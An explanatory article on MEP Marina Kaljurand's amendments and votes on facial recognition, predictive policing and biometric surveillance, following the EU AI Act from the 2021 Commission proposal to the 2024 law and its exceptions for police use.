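# Marina Kaljurand on the EU AI Act, Facial Recognition and Biometric Surveillance

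## Kaljurand's role in Parliament and its 2021 call to ban facial recognition in public

Marina Kaljurand is an Estonian lawyer, diplomat and politician who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019. She is a Social Democrat and a member of the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), which handles EU law on policing, borders and data protection. Her European Parliament profile, *Marina KALJURAND*, lists her in 2026 as a vice-chair of the committee. Since she joined, Parliament has argued repeatedly over biometric surveillance, which uses faces, gait and other bodily features to recognise and track people.

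Her earlier work on technology concerned cyber security, mainly threats to states and their networks. She has a law degree, was ambassador to several countries, including Russia and the United States, and then served as Estonia's foreign minister in 2015 and 2016. From 2014 she was also Estonia's expert in the United Nations group where governments discuss online security. She then chaired the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international body that proposed rules of conduct for the internet, until she took up her seat in Parliament. In LIBE she dealt with what police may do with cameras and software in public streets.

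### How remote biometric identification works

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their bodily features with a database. In facial recognition, software locates each face in a camera image, and a neural network converts the face into a template, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of two different people. The software compares this template with those in a database, such as a police list of wanted people, and scores the similarity of each pair. If a score passes a threshold that the operator has chosen, the system reports a match, which an officer should check before anyone acts on it.

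Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but produces more false alarms. False alarms also become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. If a single comparison wrongly yields a match once in a million times and the list holds 1,000 faces, each passer-by has about a one in a thousand chance of setting off a false alarm.

When police use facial recognition routinely, even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alerts than correct ones, as the European Parliament noted in the resolution it adopted in October 2021, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021). Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people walk through a railway station in one day and ten of them are on a police watchlist. The system recognises nine of the ten, but it also raises a false alarm for one in a thousand of the others, or about 100 people. The police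 receive about 109 alarms, and roughly 92 per cent of them point to the wrong person. Even if the false alarm rate were ten times lower, there would still be about ten false alarms and nine correct ones, because hardly anyone in the crowd is wanted.

Police can run such a search on live footage or on recordings. Live (or "real-time") identification lets officers stop a person on the spot. Retrospective identification searches recordings, usually for a particular face that interests an investigator. It leaves more time to check a match or ask a judge, but it also lets police go back through weeks of footage to work out where someone went and whom they met.

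Verification is a narrower task. A passport gate checks a traveller's face only against the photograph in their passport. It doesn't need a list of wanted people, and the traveller knows the check is happening.

### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

In April 2021, the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act, a regulation on artificial intelligence. The draft prohibited police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except to search for particular victims, such as missing children; to prevent a specific and imminent threat, such as a terrorist attack; or to find suspects of serious crimes.

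The draft contained no ban on retrospective identification. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2021) records how Ylva Johansson, then the commissioner for home affairs, explained the reasoning to members in October 2021. She said that the rules became stricter as the risk increased, and that systems that identify a person remotely counted as "high-risk". Police could use a high-risk system if it met requirements on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. So under the draft, police could not, as a rule, scan faces in a square in real time, but they could search a recording of the square later the same day.

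### What Kaljurand had proposed in committee

Parliament had begun work on police use of AI before the Commission published its draft AI Act. LIBE was preparing an own-initiative report, which states Parliament's view but does not make law. Computer Weekly reported that, according to the campaign network European Digital Rights, the report could still influence the later debates on the Act. The report's rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's text, was Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian from the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), Kaljurand's group.

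Kaljurand signed 18 amendments in committee, which are listed in *18 Amendments of Marina KALJURAND related to 2020/2016(INI)* on Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records. Parltrack's *Activities of Petar VITANOV related to 2020/2016(INI)* also lists eight of them under Vitanov's name, dated 20 July 2020. One of these eight would have allowed police to buy only AI tools that they can open up and audit. The shared amendments are evidence of what she supported, but hardly evidence that any of the ideas were hers alone.

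Kaljurand's two most important amendments on surveillance are not on Vitanov's list. In amendment 185, she called for a moratorium on facial recognition in "specific law enforcement operations" until the technical standards fully respected fundamental rights, the results were free of discrimination, and the public trusted that the technology was necessary and proportionate. She also asked for a ban on all other facial recognition "in the public sphere". In amendment 115, she stressed the need to prevent mass surveillance by AI and to ban any application that would result in it.

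Amendment 185 is stricter than the Commission's later draft in its scope. Read literally, its ban would cover shops and stadiums as well as police who scan crowds without investigating a particular case, and its moratorium does not distinguish between live and recorded images. The amendment is also more permissive, because its moratorium could end. Once the conditions were met, police could have used facial recognition in specific operations, so Kaljurand was not asking Parliament in 2020 to rule it out permanently. None of her 18 amendments called for a ban on predictive policing, the use of software to estimate who will commit a crime or where crime will occur. She mentioned it only in a list of tools whose reliability varied greatly.

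### What Parliament asked for

LIBE approved the report by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities*. The full Parliament adopted it as a resolution on 6 October 2021.

In 2021, the European Parliament called for a moratorium on police systems that identify people by their faces, except where police use them strictly to identify victims of crime. Members set conditions for lifting it: standards that fully respect fundamental rights, unbiased results, a legal framework with strict safeguards and democratic control, and empirical evidence that the technology is necessary and proportionate. Parliament used the words "permanent prohibition" in a neighbouring paragraph of the text, for the automated recognition of other features in public places, such as gait, voice, fingerprints and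 DNA. The headline of Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2021) leaves out this distinction.

Further down, members also asked the Commission to ban any processing of biometric data for law enforcement, including facial images, "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces". How much this forbids depends on what counts as mass surveillance. If every live scan of a crowd counts, this would be a complete ban on live facial recognition by police, but if a short, targeted search does not count, only the moratorium would prevent it.

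Parts of this resemble Kaljurand's amendments. She had also combined a moratorium on police use with a ban on mass surveillance, and the final text contains a request much like hers for time limits on keeping personal data. Other members tabled amendments on the same paragraphs, so the resemblance does not prove that she was the source. The final version improves on hers by requiring evidence that facial recognition is needed. She had asked for public trust in that need, which people could have even if the technology did not work.

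Members went well beyond her amendments on predictive policing. They opposed its use to forecast the behaviour of individuals or groups from past conduct, group membership, location or similar characteristics. They argued that such software can find correlations in the data but cannot establish causes or reliably predict an individual's behaviour. They also cited a LIBE visit to the United States in February 2020, when the police departments of New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, told members that they had dropped their predictive programmes as ineffective and discriminatory and had turned to community policing. Parliament credited this change with a fall in crime, but the support for that claim is weak because the resolution contains no figures and crime rates change for many reasons. The police departments' own disappointment with the software is better evidence against predictive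 policing.

Members also wanted to ban police from using private face databases. They cited Clearview AI, whose database held more than three billion pictures that, according to the resolution, the company had collected illegally from social networks and other websites. Unlike a list of wanted people, a database like Clearview's lets police find almost anyone who has appeared in a photograph online, including people they have no reason to look for.

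### The case for a ban and the case for exceptions

In the debate of 4 October 2021, speakers on both sides rejected mass surveillance but disagreed about whether police could look for a few people in a public place without engaging in it.

Vitanov opened by telling the European Parliament that faulty facial recognition had led to arrests of innocent people, and that the victims tended to be poor people, immigrants, people of colour or Eastern Europeans. This is a serious objection to the systems then in use, but it weakens as they improve. Johansson replied that accuracy had risen significantly and that experts must confirm each potential match before anyone acts on it. On its own, the argument about errors supports a moratorium like the one in Kaljurand's amendment.

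Vitanov also argued that people would lose the anonymity of a crowd if a camera could recognise every one of them, and that some might then stay away from a strike or a demonstration. This argument does not depend on the system making errors, and a more accurate system makes the problem worse. Brando Benifei, an Italian S&D member who was drafting Parliament's position on the AI Act, also warned of abuse in cities or states with little respect for the separation of powers, and wanted the Commission's exceptions deleted. The technology gives him some support, because cameras have to measure every face that passes to find one missing child. The exceptions therefore require the same equipment, in the same places, as the practice that the law forbids.

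Most members who wanted exceptions belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), Parliament's largest group, on the centre-right. Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian member, argued that Parliament should judge each use in its context, with limits on time and place, democratic oversight and prior authorisation where necessary. His Spanish colleague Javier Zarzalejos preferred prior approval by a judge to an absolute prohibition. Maite Pagazaurtundúa, from the liberal Renew group, pointed out that impunity also damages rights, especially those of victims, and said she had doubts about the moratorium.

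The examples on this side varied in relevance. Johansson told members that Dutch police had caught the suspected killers of the journalist Peter R. de Vries within the hour, with the help of smart cameras. But the police had part of a car's registration number and used the cameras to track a car. She also described 3,000 terabytes of data that police in one German state had seized in child abuse investigations, which one officer would need more than 2,000 years to view. That is a strong reason to let computers sort seized files, but it does not justify scanning people in the street. Fabienne Keller, a French member of Renew, gave a more relevant example. She said facial recognition had helped investigators identify and find suspects after the Paris attacks of November 2015, but did not say whether they had used live images or recordings. No speaker said how many suspects or missing children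 had been found through live identification in public places.

A judge can limit whom the police look for, where and for how long, but other passers-by will still have their faces measured and compared with a list. If this harms people even when there is no match, because they can no longer count on being anonymous in public, the safeguards do not solve the main problem. Otherwise, the EPP's position is defensible, provided that the cases stay few and the judges are strict.

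### The votes, and what is known of hers

On 5 October members rejected amendments from the EPP. Mangin, in *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*, reported that these aimed, among other things, to remove the call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance. Parliament took six roll-call votes on the file, which record each member's choice by name. Parltrack lists two on the paragraph about mass surveillance, one on the whole text, and one each on amendments to the paragraphs about predictive policing, the facial recognition moratorium and the ban on biometric mass surveillance. The resolution passed by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions.

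Kaljurand did not speak in the debate or file a written statement. Parltrack's *51 Plenary speeches of Marina KALJURAND* lists nothing on the subject either. The closest entry is a joint debate on six reports, three about online platforms and three about AI in general. Her vote is not established for any of the six roll calls, whether on the amendments or on the whole text. Rogal (2021), in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*, reported that the S&D voted for the resolution "without exception", while all but seven EPP members opposed it. If that is right, she did not vote against the final text, but she may have been absent. Rogal does not say how S&D members voted on the amendments.

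Her committee amendments are therefore the strongest evidence of her own view at this stage. In June 2022, eight months after the resolution, she signed more amendments, this time to the AI Act. Parltrack's *33 Amendments of Marina KALJURAND related to 2021/0106(COD)* reproduces them.

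## Kaljurand's 2022 amendments to the AI Act

The 33 amendments date from 13 June 2022, when LIBE was working on the AI Act together with the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO). The rapporteurs, one from each committee, were Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew. On 30 June the committees debated some 3,000 amendments, according to Agence Europe. The European Parliament's Danish minutes of that meeting, *Protokol Mødet den 30. juni 2022* (2022), list Vitanov among the speakers, but not Kaljurand.

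Article 5 of the Commission's draft banned a few practices, and Annex III listed many of the permitted "high-risk" uses. Kaljurand signed amendments to make the rules stricter, some by adding bans and others by lengthening the high-risk list.

| Part of the draft | Her amendments | What they would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions (Article 3) | 4 | New wording for "AI system" and "biometric data", and two new terms |
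| Bans (Article 5) | 5 | Five new bans |
| Rules on what counts as high-risk (Article 6) | 2 | Adds systems that become risky in combination and some systems without a fixed purpose |
| Requirements for high-risk systems and duties of their makers (Articles 8 to 16) | 8 | Wider checks on risk, bias, data and performance |
| Duties of the organisations that use them (Articles 29 and 29a) | 4 | Independent oversight, incident reports, notice to people affected, impact assessments |
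| List of high-risk uses (Annex III) | 8 | Three additions and five deletions |
| Technical documentation (Annex IV) | 2 | More detail on foreseeable uses and on links with other systems |

Fifteen of the 33 amendments deal with biometric data, emotion detection, crime prediction, migration control or automated decisions by the state. None deals with biometric categorisation, which is the use of bodily data to sort people by traits such as sex or ethnicity.

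### What counts as biometric data

The Commission defined biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Amendment 1022 replaced this with a reference to the definition in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The two definitions had the same content, so the amendment would have changed nothing at first, but any later change to the GDPR definition, such as narrowing it, would also have applied to the AI Act.

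The scope of a ban depends on how its terms are defined. The Commission's text, which the EU's legal database EUR-Lex prints beside Parliament's later version, defined an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. A shop that used a camera to judge customers' moods from their posture, with images too coarse to identify anyone, could argue that it processed no biometric data and that rules on emotion recognition therefore did not apply to it.

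Amendment 1022 would have left that loophole open, because the GDPR definition also covers only data that can identify a person. Kaljurand's additions to the high-risk list come closer to closing it. They refer to "biometric or biometrics-based data", and the second term presumably covers bodily data that cannot identify anyone, but none of her 33 amendments defines it.

Amendment 1030 added a definition of "biometric identification". The Commission had defined only remote biometric identification, where the operator does not know in advance who will be there. The new definition covered automated recognition of the face, gait, voice, heart rate, odour, keystrokes and other features by comparison with a database of many people. It did not distinguish between live and recorded images or between police and private companies, so a ban that used the term would have covered them all.

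The amendment contained no such ban, though, and the Commission's own ban used the narrower term "real-time" remote biometric identification. The amendment was also confusingly drafted, because it gave the purpose as "verification" of identity, the narrower task that a passport gate performs, but then described a search through many records.

In Amendment 921, Kaljurand and her co-signatories proposed defining an AI system by what the software can do, such as perceive, learn, reason or model, rather than by the Commission's list of programming techniques in an annex. This would have made it harder to escape the law by using an unlisted technique, but the words "for example" before these abilities left the boundary vague.

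### Five new bans

The ban on predictive policing is the clearest change from her position in 2020, when none of her amendments included one. The Commission had listed such software as high-risk in two entries, one for assessing a person's risk of offending, reoffending or becoming a victim, and one for predicting crime based on profiling, personality traits or past criminal behaviour.

Amendment 1307 would have prohibited the sale and use of AI that predicts offences by analysing data on "natural persons, groups or locations". It would therefore have covered software that marks streets for extra patrols as well as software that scores individuals. The ban was not limited to the police, so it would also have applied to a security company that tried to predict which customers would steal.

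Amendments 3149 and 3178 deleted the two high-risk entries, which made sense for uses that would become illegal. But the first deletion also took tools that estimate who is in danger, for example from a violent partner, off the high-risk list. Police would have lost these tools if the ban covered them, and could have used them without the high-risk safeguards if it did not. Either result would have been worse for victims than an explicit exception.

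The Commission's high-risk list also had two entries for lie detectors and tools that detect a person's emotional state, one for police and one for migration authorities. Amendment 1225 banned AI "polygraphs and similar tools" that detect emotional state or trustworthiness, and amendments 3160 and 3194 deleted the two entries. The ban had no exceptions and also applied to private users, so an employer could not have used such a tool on job applicants. It might not have stopped an advertiser from measuring whether people smile at a poster, since that has little in common with a polygraph.

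The Commission had not proposed restricting the mass collection of facial images from the internet. Amendment 1288 prohibited anyone from creating or expanding biometric databases through "untargeted or generalised scraping" of social media profiles, CCTV footage or equivalent sources. The ban would have applied to companies like Clearview AI and protected data on voices and gaits as well as faces. It did not forbid police from searching existing databases, although Parliament had called for such a ban in 2021.

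The Commission had classed AI systems as high-risk if they assess whether someone who enters or wants to enter a member state poses a security, health or irregular immigration risk. Amendment 1322 would have banned the use of AI for these assessments, and for profiling by migration, asylum and border authorities, except to identify people who need care or support. Border guards could still have judged travellers' cases themselves, without an automated risk score. Amendment 3197 would have deleted the corresponding entry from the high-risk list.

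The remaining ban, in amendment 1319, covered AI "aimed at automating judicial or similarly intrusive binding decisions by state actors". The Commission had classed software that helps judges research facts and law as high-risk. The amendment would still have let judges use such software, but it would have barred courts from automating the decision itself.

### Live and retrospective facial recognition

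Kaljurand's amendments left the Commission's proposed rules on live facial recognition unchanged. Police could still have used it for the three purposes in the draft, and the ban would still not have applied to private companies. A supermarket could have compared its customers with a list of shoplifters without breaking the ban, although data protection law would have applied. Retrospective identification would have remained legal but classified as high-risk.

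Other Social Democrats wanted to go further and delete all three exceptions. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List on the Draft Report* (2023) names the members behind each amendment. Vitanov, Birgit Sippel of Germany, Bettina Vollath of Austria, Tsvetelina Penkova of Bulgaria and Juan Fernando López Aguilar of Spain signed amendments to delete the exceptions. With Paul Tang of the Netherlands, they also signed amendments to delete the paragraphs on how police would obtain permission for a search. Benifei led a second group of S&D members who proposed the same deletions. Kaljurand's name is not on any of these amendments, or on any other amendment to the article's rules on live identification.

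This is striking because the same five members signed most of her other amendments. It does not prove that she wanted to keep the exceptions, since she may have left the matter to colleagues whose amendments already covered it. But the 2022 amendments do not show that she proposed a full ban on facial recognition in public. Her stronger text on that subject is amendment 185 of 2020.

### Safeguards for systems that remain legal

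Some of her other amendments would have restricted facial recognition indirectly, through rules for high-risk systems. The Commission's list of these systems included both live and retrospective identification. The most demanding amendment, 2078, would have required a fundamental rights impact assessment from any organisation that wanted to use a system on the list. The organisation would have to describe the system's purpose, the area and period of its use, the people it would affect and the likely harm to their rights, with particular attention to vulnerable groups. It could not use the system without a detailed plan to reduce that harm.

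The organisation would then have to involve representatives of the people affected, give bodies such as equality and data protection agencies six weeks to respond, and publish the results. It would have to repeat the assessment for "each new deployment", a term the amendment does not define. Police could complete the process once and then search as often as the law allowed if the term meant the introduction of a new system, but the six weeks would rule out an urgent search for a missing child if it meant every police operation.

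Amendment 2072 required organisations to tell people when a high-risk system made or helped make a decision about them. It contained no exception for criminal investigations, so police might have had to warn a suspect they had identified from a recording but not yet arrested. Amendment 2036 required the staff who oversee a system to be trained and independent, and barred them from taking instructions from anybody. This would have made it harder for a superior to press an officer into accepting a doubtful match, but it fits badly with a police chain of command.

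Amendment 2056 added "near misses" to the malfunctions that organisations must report to the system's maker. A false match that an officer notices just before an arrest would be an example.

Amendment 1849 listed, for makers of high-risk systems, the true positive rate as one measure of performance. In facial recognition, this is the share of wanted people the system recognises when they pass the camera. It is a poor guide on its own, because a system with a high rate can still raise many false alarms. The amendment also mentioned accuracy and reliability, but it would have been more useful if it had named the false alarm rate.

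Amendment 1701 concerned bias from "feedback loops", where a system's output becomes its later input. Crime prediction is a well-known example. Police patrol where the software sends them, record more offences there, and feed those records back into the software.

Three additions to the high-risk list covered systems that use bodily data to detect whether someone is present at work, in education or at a border (amendment 3067), to check alertness or compliance with safety rules (3075), or to help diagnose illness (3080). They applied to systems that "are or may be used" for these purposes, while the Commission's entries depended on the maker's intended purpose. Under her wording, a company could not have avoided the rules by leaving the purpose out of its instructions.

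The same concern explains several of her more general amendments, which dealt with AI "with indeterminate uses", meaning systems sold without a specific purpose. Amendment 1452 also classed systems as high-risk if combining them created a foreseeable high risk. For example, software that follows a person from camera to camera becomes more intrusive when connected to a database of names.

### What her signature shows

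Kaljurand tabled these amendments with other S&D members. Vitanov, Vollath, Penkova and López Aguilar co-signed all 13 of her amendments to Articles 3 to 9, according to the European Parliament's voting list. Sippel signed all but the definition of an AI system. Maria Grapini of Romania signed 11, Tang five and Benifei three. The list also names Kaljurand on amendment 1117, another definition, which is not among the 33 amendments Parltrack lists.

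As with the shared amendments of 2020, her signature shows what she supported, but not who wrote the text, how much she cared about it or whether she would have chosen the same wording on her own. Parltrack prints no justification with any of the 33 amendments, so they don't show her reasons either.

Kaljurand seems to have chosen which amendments to sign. Parltrack (2022) lists 441 amendments to the AI Act under Sippel's name, more than 13 times as many as under Kaljurand's, and the group that signed with Vitanov changed from one amendment to the next. Her signature on the proposed bans on predictive policing and migrant profiling is therefore some evidence of her own views.

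### The committee vote of 11 May 2023

The committees did not vote on most of these texts individually because the political groups had agreed on compromise amendments, each covering a large part of the law. If members adopted a compromise, the individual amendments to that part fell without a vote. Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament* describes "long months of internal negotiations" before the agreement. On 11 May 2023 the committees approved the whole text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. How Kaljurand voted that day is not established.

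A compromise could still include her ideas. The table compares her main changes with the committee report that the European Parliament (2023) published on 22 May.

| What Kaljurand had signed | The committees' text |
|---|---|
| GDPR definition of biometric data (1022) | Kept |
| Definition of biometric identification (1030) | Kept in substance, with "establishing" an identity in place of "verification" |
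| Functional definition of an AI system (921) | Different wording, but also without the list of techniques |
| Ban on predictive policing (1307) | Kept where the prediction rests on profiling or on people's traits, location or past crimes |
| Ban on scraping for biometric databases (1288) | Kept for facial images only, but from the whole internet |
| Ban on lie detectors and emotion detection (1225) | Partly kept: no emotion detection in policing, border control, workplaces or education, but lie detectors stayed on the high-risk list |
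| Ban on risk assessment of migrants (1322) | Dropped; such systems stayed high-risk |
| Ban on automated judicial decisions (1319) | Dropped |
| High-risk entries for presence, alertness and diagnosis (3067, 3075, 3080) | Replaced by a general entry on inferring personal characteristics from bodily data |
| Notice to people affected (2072) | Kept |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (2078) | Largely kept, including the six weeks for consultation |

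The committees' version of the predictive policing ban was narrower than Amendment 1307, which plainly covered software that ranks streets by expected crime. The committees' version focused on data about people, so it might not have covered a purely geographical system. More was lost on migration, because authorities could still score travellers and asylum seekers.

The voting list shows that members of the Left, Renew and the Greens had also tabled amendments that overlapped with the scraping ban, and that the Left had done the same on predictive policing. The survival of these proposals therefore does not prove Kaljurand's influence.

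The committees went further on facial recognition than anything Kaljurand had signed in 2022. They banned live remote identification in publicly accessible places by anyone, without exceptions. They also banned retrospective identification, except where police had a judge's permission and were investigating a serious crime. Both bans were in the text that the full Parliament adopted on 14 June (Pingen, 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*).

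## Her votes on the AI Act in 2023 and 2024, and what the law now allows

Kaljurand's only confirmed vote on the AI Act was in committee on 11 May 2023, when she voted for it. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists her among 83 members in favour, though press reports gave the number as 84.

Kaljurand's yes vote is weak evidence that she wanted the committees' total ban on live facial recognition, because members voted on the whole text at once. Zarzalejos, who had argued in 2021 for requiring a judge's approval instead of an absolute ban, also voted yes. So did Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Pirate Party who sat with the Greens and was one of Parliament's firmest opponents of facial recognition. Members who disliked the package could abstain, as the Estonian liberal Andrus Ansip did, so Kaljurand evidently found it acceptable, including the total ban.

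### The plenary vote of 14 June 2023

The full Parliament adopted the text as its negotiating mandate by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Before that, members voted on whether to let police use live facial recognition after all.

The EPP had already won one concession, which let police search recordings with a court's permission. Agence Europe reported that other groups were therefore surprised when the EPP tabled amendments in the week before the vote to bring back the exceptions for live use. Euronews (2023) reported that these exceptions covered searches for missing people, the prevention of terrorist attacks and the detection of criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant.

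All of the amendments failed, but the vote on an exception for missing children was close. The Irish Times' *Battle over facial recognition as EU makes groundbreaking AI law* (2023) reported that it lost by 268 votes to 300. A more general EPP text, stating that the benefits of live identification could sometimes outweigh its risks, lost by 233 votes to 327.

HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists 28 roll calls on amendments and parts of the text that day, ten of them on Article 5, which contains the bans. Kaljurand's votes in these roll calls and on the mandate are unconfirmed. She may have been one of the 300 who rejected the exception for missing children.

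### What changed between the mandate and the final law

Parliament then negotiated with the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, in closed talks called trilogues. The talks ended in December 2023 after a 37-hour final round. The table compares the mandate with the text that the European Parliament (2024) adopted in March 2024. Article numbers refer to the published law.

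| Practice | Parliament's mandate, June 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public places | Banned for everyone, without exceptions | Banned for law enforcement, with three groups of exceptions (Article 5(1)(h)) |
| Retrospective identification | Banned, except for police who have a judge's permission and are investigating a serious crime | Legal but high-risk; police need permission for most searches for a suspect (Article 26(10)) |
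| Predictive policing | Banned where it rests on profiling or on people's traits, location or past crimes | Banned where it predicts an individual's crimes solely from profiling or personality traits (Article 5(1)(d)) |
| Biometric categorisation | Banned for sensitive characteristics, including gender, ethnicity and citizenship status | Banned for inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation (Article 5(1)(g)) |
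| Emotion recognition | Banned in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons (Article 5(1)(f)) |
| Scraping of face images | Banned when untargeted, from the internet or CCTV | Same ban (Article 5(1)(e)) |

Only the scraping ban, which was already narrower than Kaljurand's version, came through the negotiations intact.

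The word "solely" weakens the ban on predictive policing the most. Software that scores a released prisoner from a personality profile alone is illegal, but a tool that also considers verified facts about earlier offences can remain in use as a high-risk system. The ban also exempts software that helps an officer assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. Software that ranks streets by expected burglaries generally falls outside the ban because it makes no prediction about an individual. Kaljurand's amendment 1307 would have prohibited such software.

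The final ban on biometric categorisation leaves out gender and citizenship status, both of which Pingen lists among the characteristics in the mandate. An advertising screen may therefore estimate whether a passer-by is a man or a woman. The ban also doesn't cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". That last phrase is badly drafted and could refer only to sorting images that police already hold, or could exempt police much more widely.

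Police and border authorities may still use lie detectors and emotion recognition if they follow the rules for high-risk systems. The final law did improve the definition of biometric data (Article 3(34)) by no longer requiring that the data allow a person to be uniquely identified, a condition that Kaljurand's amendment 1022 would have kept. But the data must still be personal data, so the loophole for images too coarse to identify anyone could remain.

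### When police may use live facial recognition

Article 5(1)(h) lets police use live identification in publicly accessible places where this is strictly necessary for one of these aims:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable;
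- to locate or identify a person suspected of a crime listed in Annex II, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

Annex II has 16 entries, including terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking, environmental crime, and "organised or armed robbery". The Commission's draft had used the European arrest warrant's list of 32 offences and a threshold of three years.

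Under Article 5(5), police may use these exceptions only in member states that have passed a law permitting live identification. A state may allow fewer uses than the AI Act does, or none.

Where national law permits real-time remote biometric identification, Article 5(3) requires police to get prior approval for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. That body may approve a request only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the search is necessary and proportionate. It must also limit the search to the time, place and people strictly necessary.

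In a justified emergency, police may start using the system without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all data and results. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

Article 5(2) adds that police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the specific person they are looking for. They must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database, although registration can wait in an emergency.

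These rules apply to law enforcement. The mandate would also have stopped shops, stadiums and other private operators from identifying people in real time. The final law instead treats their systems as high-risk, and whether they may use them depends mostly on data protection law. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2(3)).

### When police may search recordings

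The rules on recordings are much looser. Under Article 26(10), police who search for a particular suspect or convicted person must ask a court or an administrative authority for permission, beforehand or within 48 hours. An administrative authority's decision must be binding and open to court review. If the answer is no, police must stop and delete the personal data connected with the search.

There is no minimum sentence or list of crimes, so a search for a shoplifter can qualify. Police also do not need permission for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. For example, they can compare a thief's face from a shop's camera with a police database to find a name.

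The law forbids police from making untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a specific missing person. Police therefore may not identify everyone at a demonstration just to keep a record of who came. But if someone there smashes a window, police can search the footage for that person, and the software will have to process the faces of others nearby.

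### A robbery suspect at a railway station

Suppose a man robs a jeweller's shop at gunpoint. Police have a clear picture of his face and think he will leave the city by train, so they want to scan the faces of travellers at the station. They miss him, and two days later they want to search the station's recordings to find out which train he took.

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have let police run the live search if national law allowed it, because armed robbery was on the arrest warrant list and normally carries a sentence long enough to qualify. Police would have needed approval from a court or an independent authority, but in an emergency they could have asked for it during or after the search, with no fixed deadline. The proposal required no approval for searching the recordings.

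Parliament's mandate would have made the live search illegal and would probably have blocked the second search too. It allowed police to search recordings only for the serious crimes listed in Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. These include terrorism, human trafficking, drug and arms trafficking, and organised crime, but not robbery. Police could have searched the footage if the robber belonged to an organised gang, but not if he had acted alone. That distinction is hard to justify for an armed robbery, especially since a judge would have had to approve the search.

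The final law permits both searches. Armed robbery is listed in Annex II, so police can scan the station live if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, national law allows such scans and they obtain approval. Article 26(10) lets them search the recordings with approval, which they can request up to 48 hours after they start the search.

If the man had no gun and no accomplices, his crime would be simple robbery, which is not in Annex II. Police could not then scan the station live unless he had also committed a listed crime, such as grievous bodily injury. They could still search the recordings two days later, when the software would compare the same travellers' faces with the same picture.

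### The vote of 13 March 2024

Parliament approved the final law by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that 129 S&D members voted for the law, none against, one abstained and ten did not vote. Kaljurand, an S&D member, therefore did not vote against it, but whether she voted for it is unconfirmed.

Even a confirmed vote in favour would be weak evidence of her view of the biometric rules, because members voted on one agreed text that also covered medical devices, recruitment software, chatbots and general-purpose AI models. Someone who thought the police exceptions too wide could still have preferred this law to none, since rejecting it would also have meant losing the bans on scraping and on emotion recognition at work. In 2021, Benifei wanted the Commission's exceptions deleted, yet he later negotiated and defended a law that contains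 them.

Kaljurand is not known to have explained her position on the final law in a speech, an interview or a written statement. Parltrack lists only her amendments under the file.

### The dispute over the exceptions

Amnesty International (2023) welcomed Parliament's mandate but wanted more, including a ban on the development, sale and export of facial recognition for mass surveillance. Its adviser Mher Hakobyan said there was "no human rights compliant way" to use remote biometric identification and that no technical fix could change this. If that is right, court approval cannot make a live search acceptable. The final law does not adopt Amnesty's position. Its ban on live identification covers only the use of the systems, so European companies may still make and export them.

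European Digital Rights (EDRi) had also praised the mandate. Its *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) listed five prohibitions in the mandate that would help stop biometric mass surveillance, starting with the total ban on live identification. The final law does not include that total ban. Breyer objected that the law would legitimise mass surveillance instead of preventing it, because governments could now point to EU rules that describe how to carry it out.

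Benifei defended the outcome, saying in Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) that thanks to Parliament, "unacceptable AI practices will be banned in Europe". He has a good case compared with the Commission's draft, which did not ban scraping, emotion recognition or predictive policing and did not require permission to search recordings. Parliament's negotiators also had limited support for a total ban on live identification. The largest group in Parliament opposed it, and 268 members had voted for an exception even in June 2023.

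The critics are right, however, that the safeguards do little for people who are not under suspicion, since the system still scans the other travellers at the station when a court has approved its use. Once a city has installed the equipment, a later government only has to change the law to use it more widely.

Breyer's objection is weaker in countries that have not passed a law permitting live facial recognition, since police there now face a ban and previously had no EU-level limit. It is stronger where a government adopts every exception. Article 5(6) requires national authorities to report annually on the use of live identification, and these reports should eventually show how often police rely on the exceptions.

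### What the AI omnibus postponed

The bans in Article 5 and the conditions for live police searches have applied since 2 February 2025. The AI omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to follow in August 2026, and added a ban on AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent.

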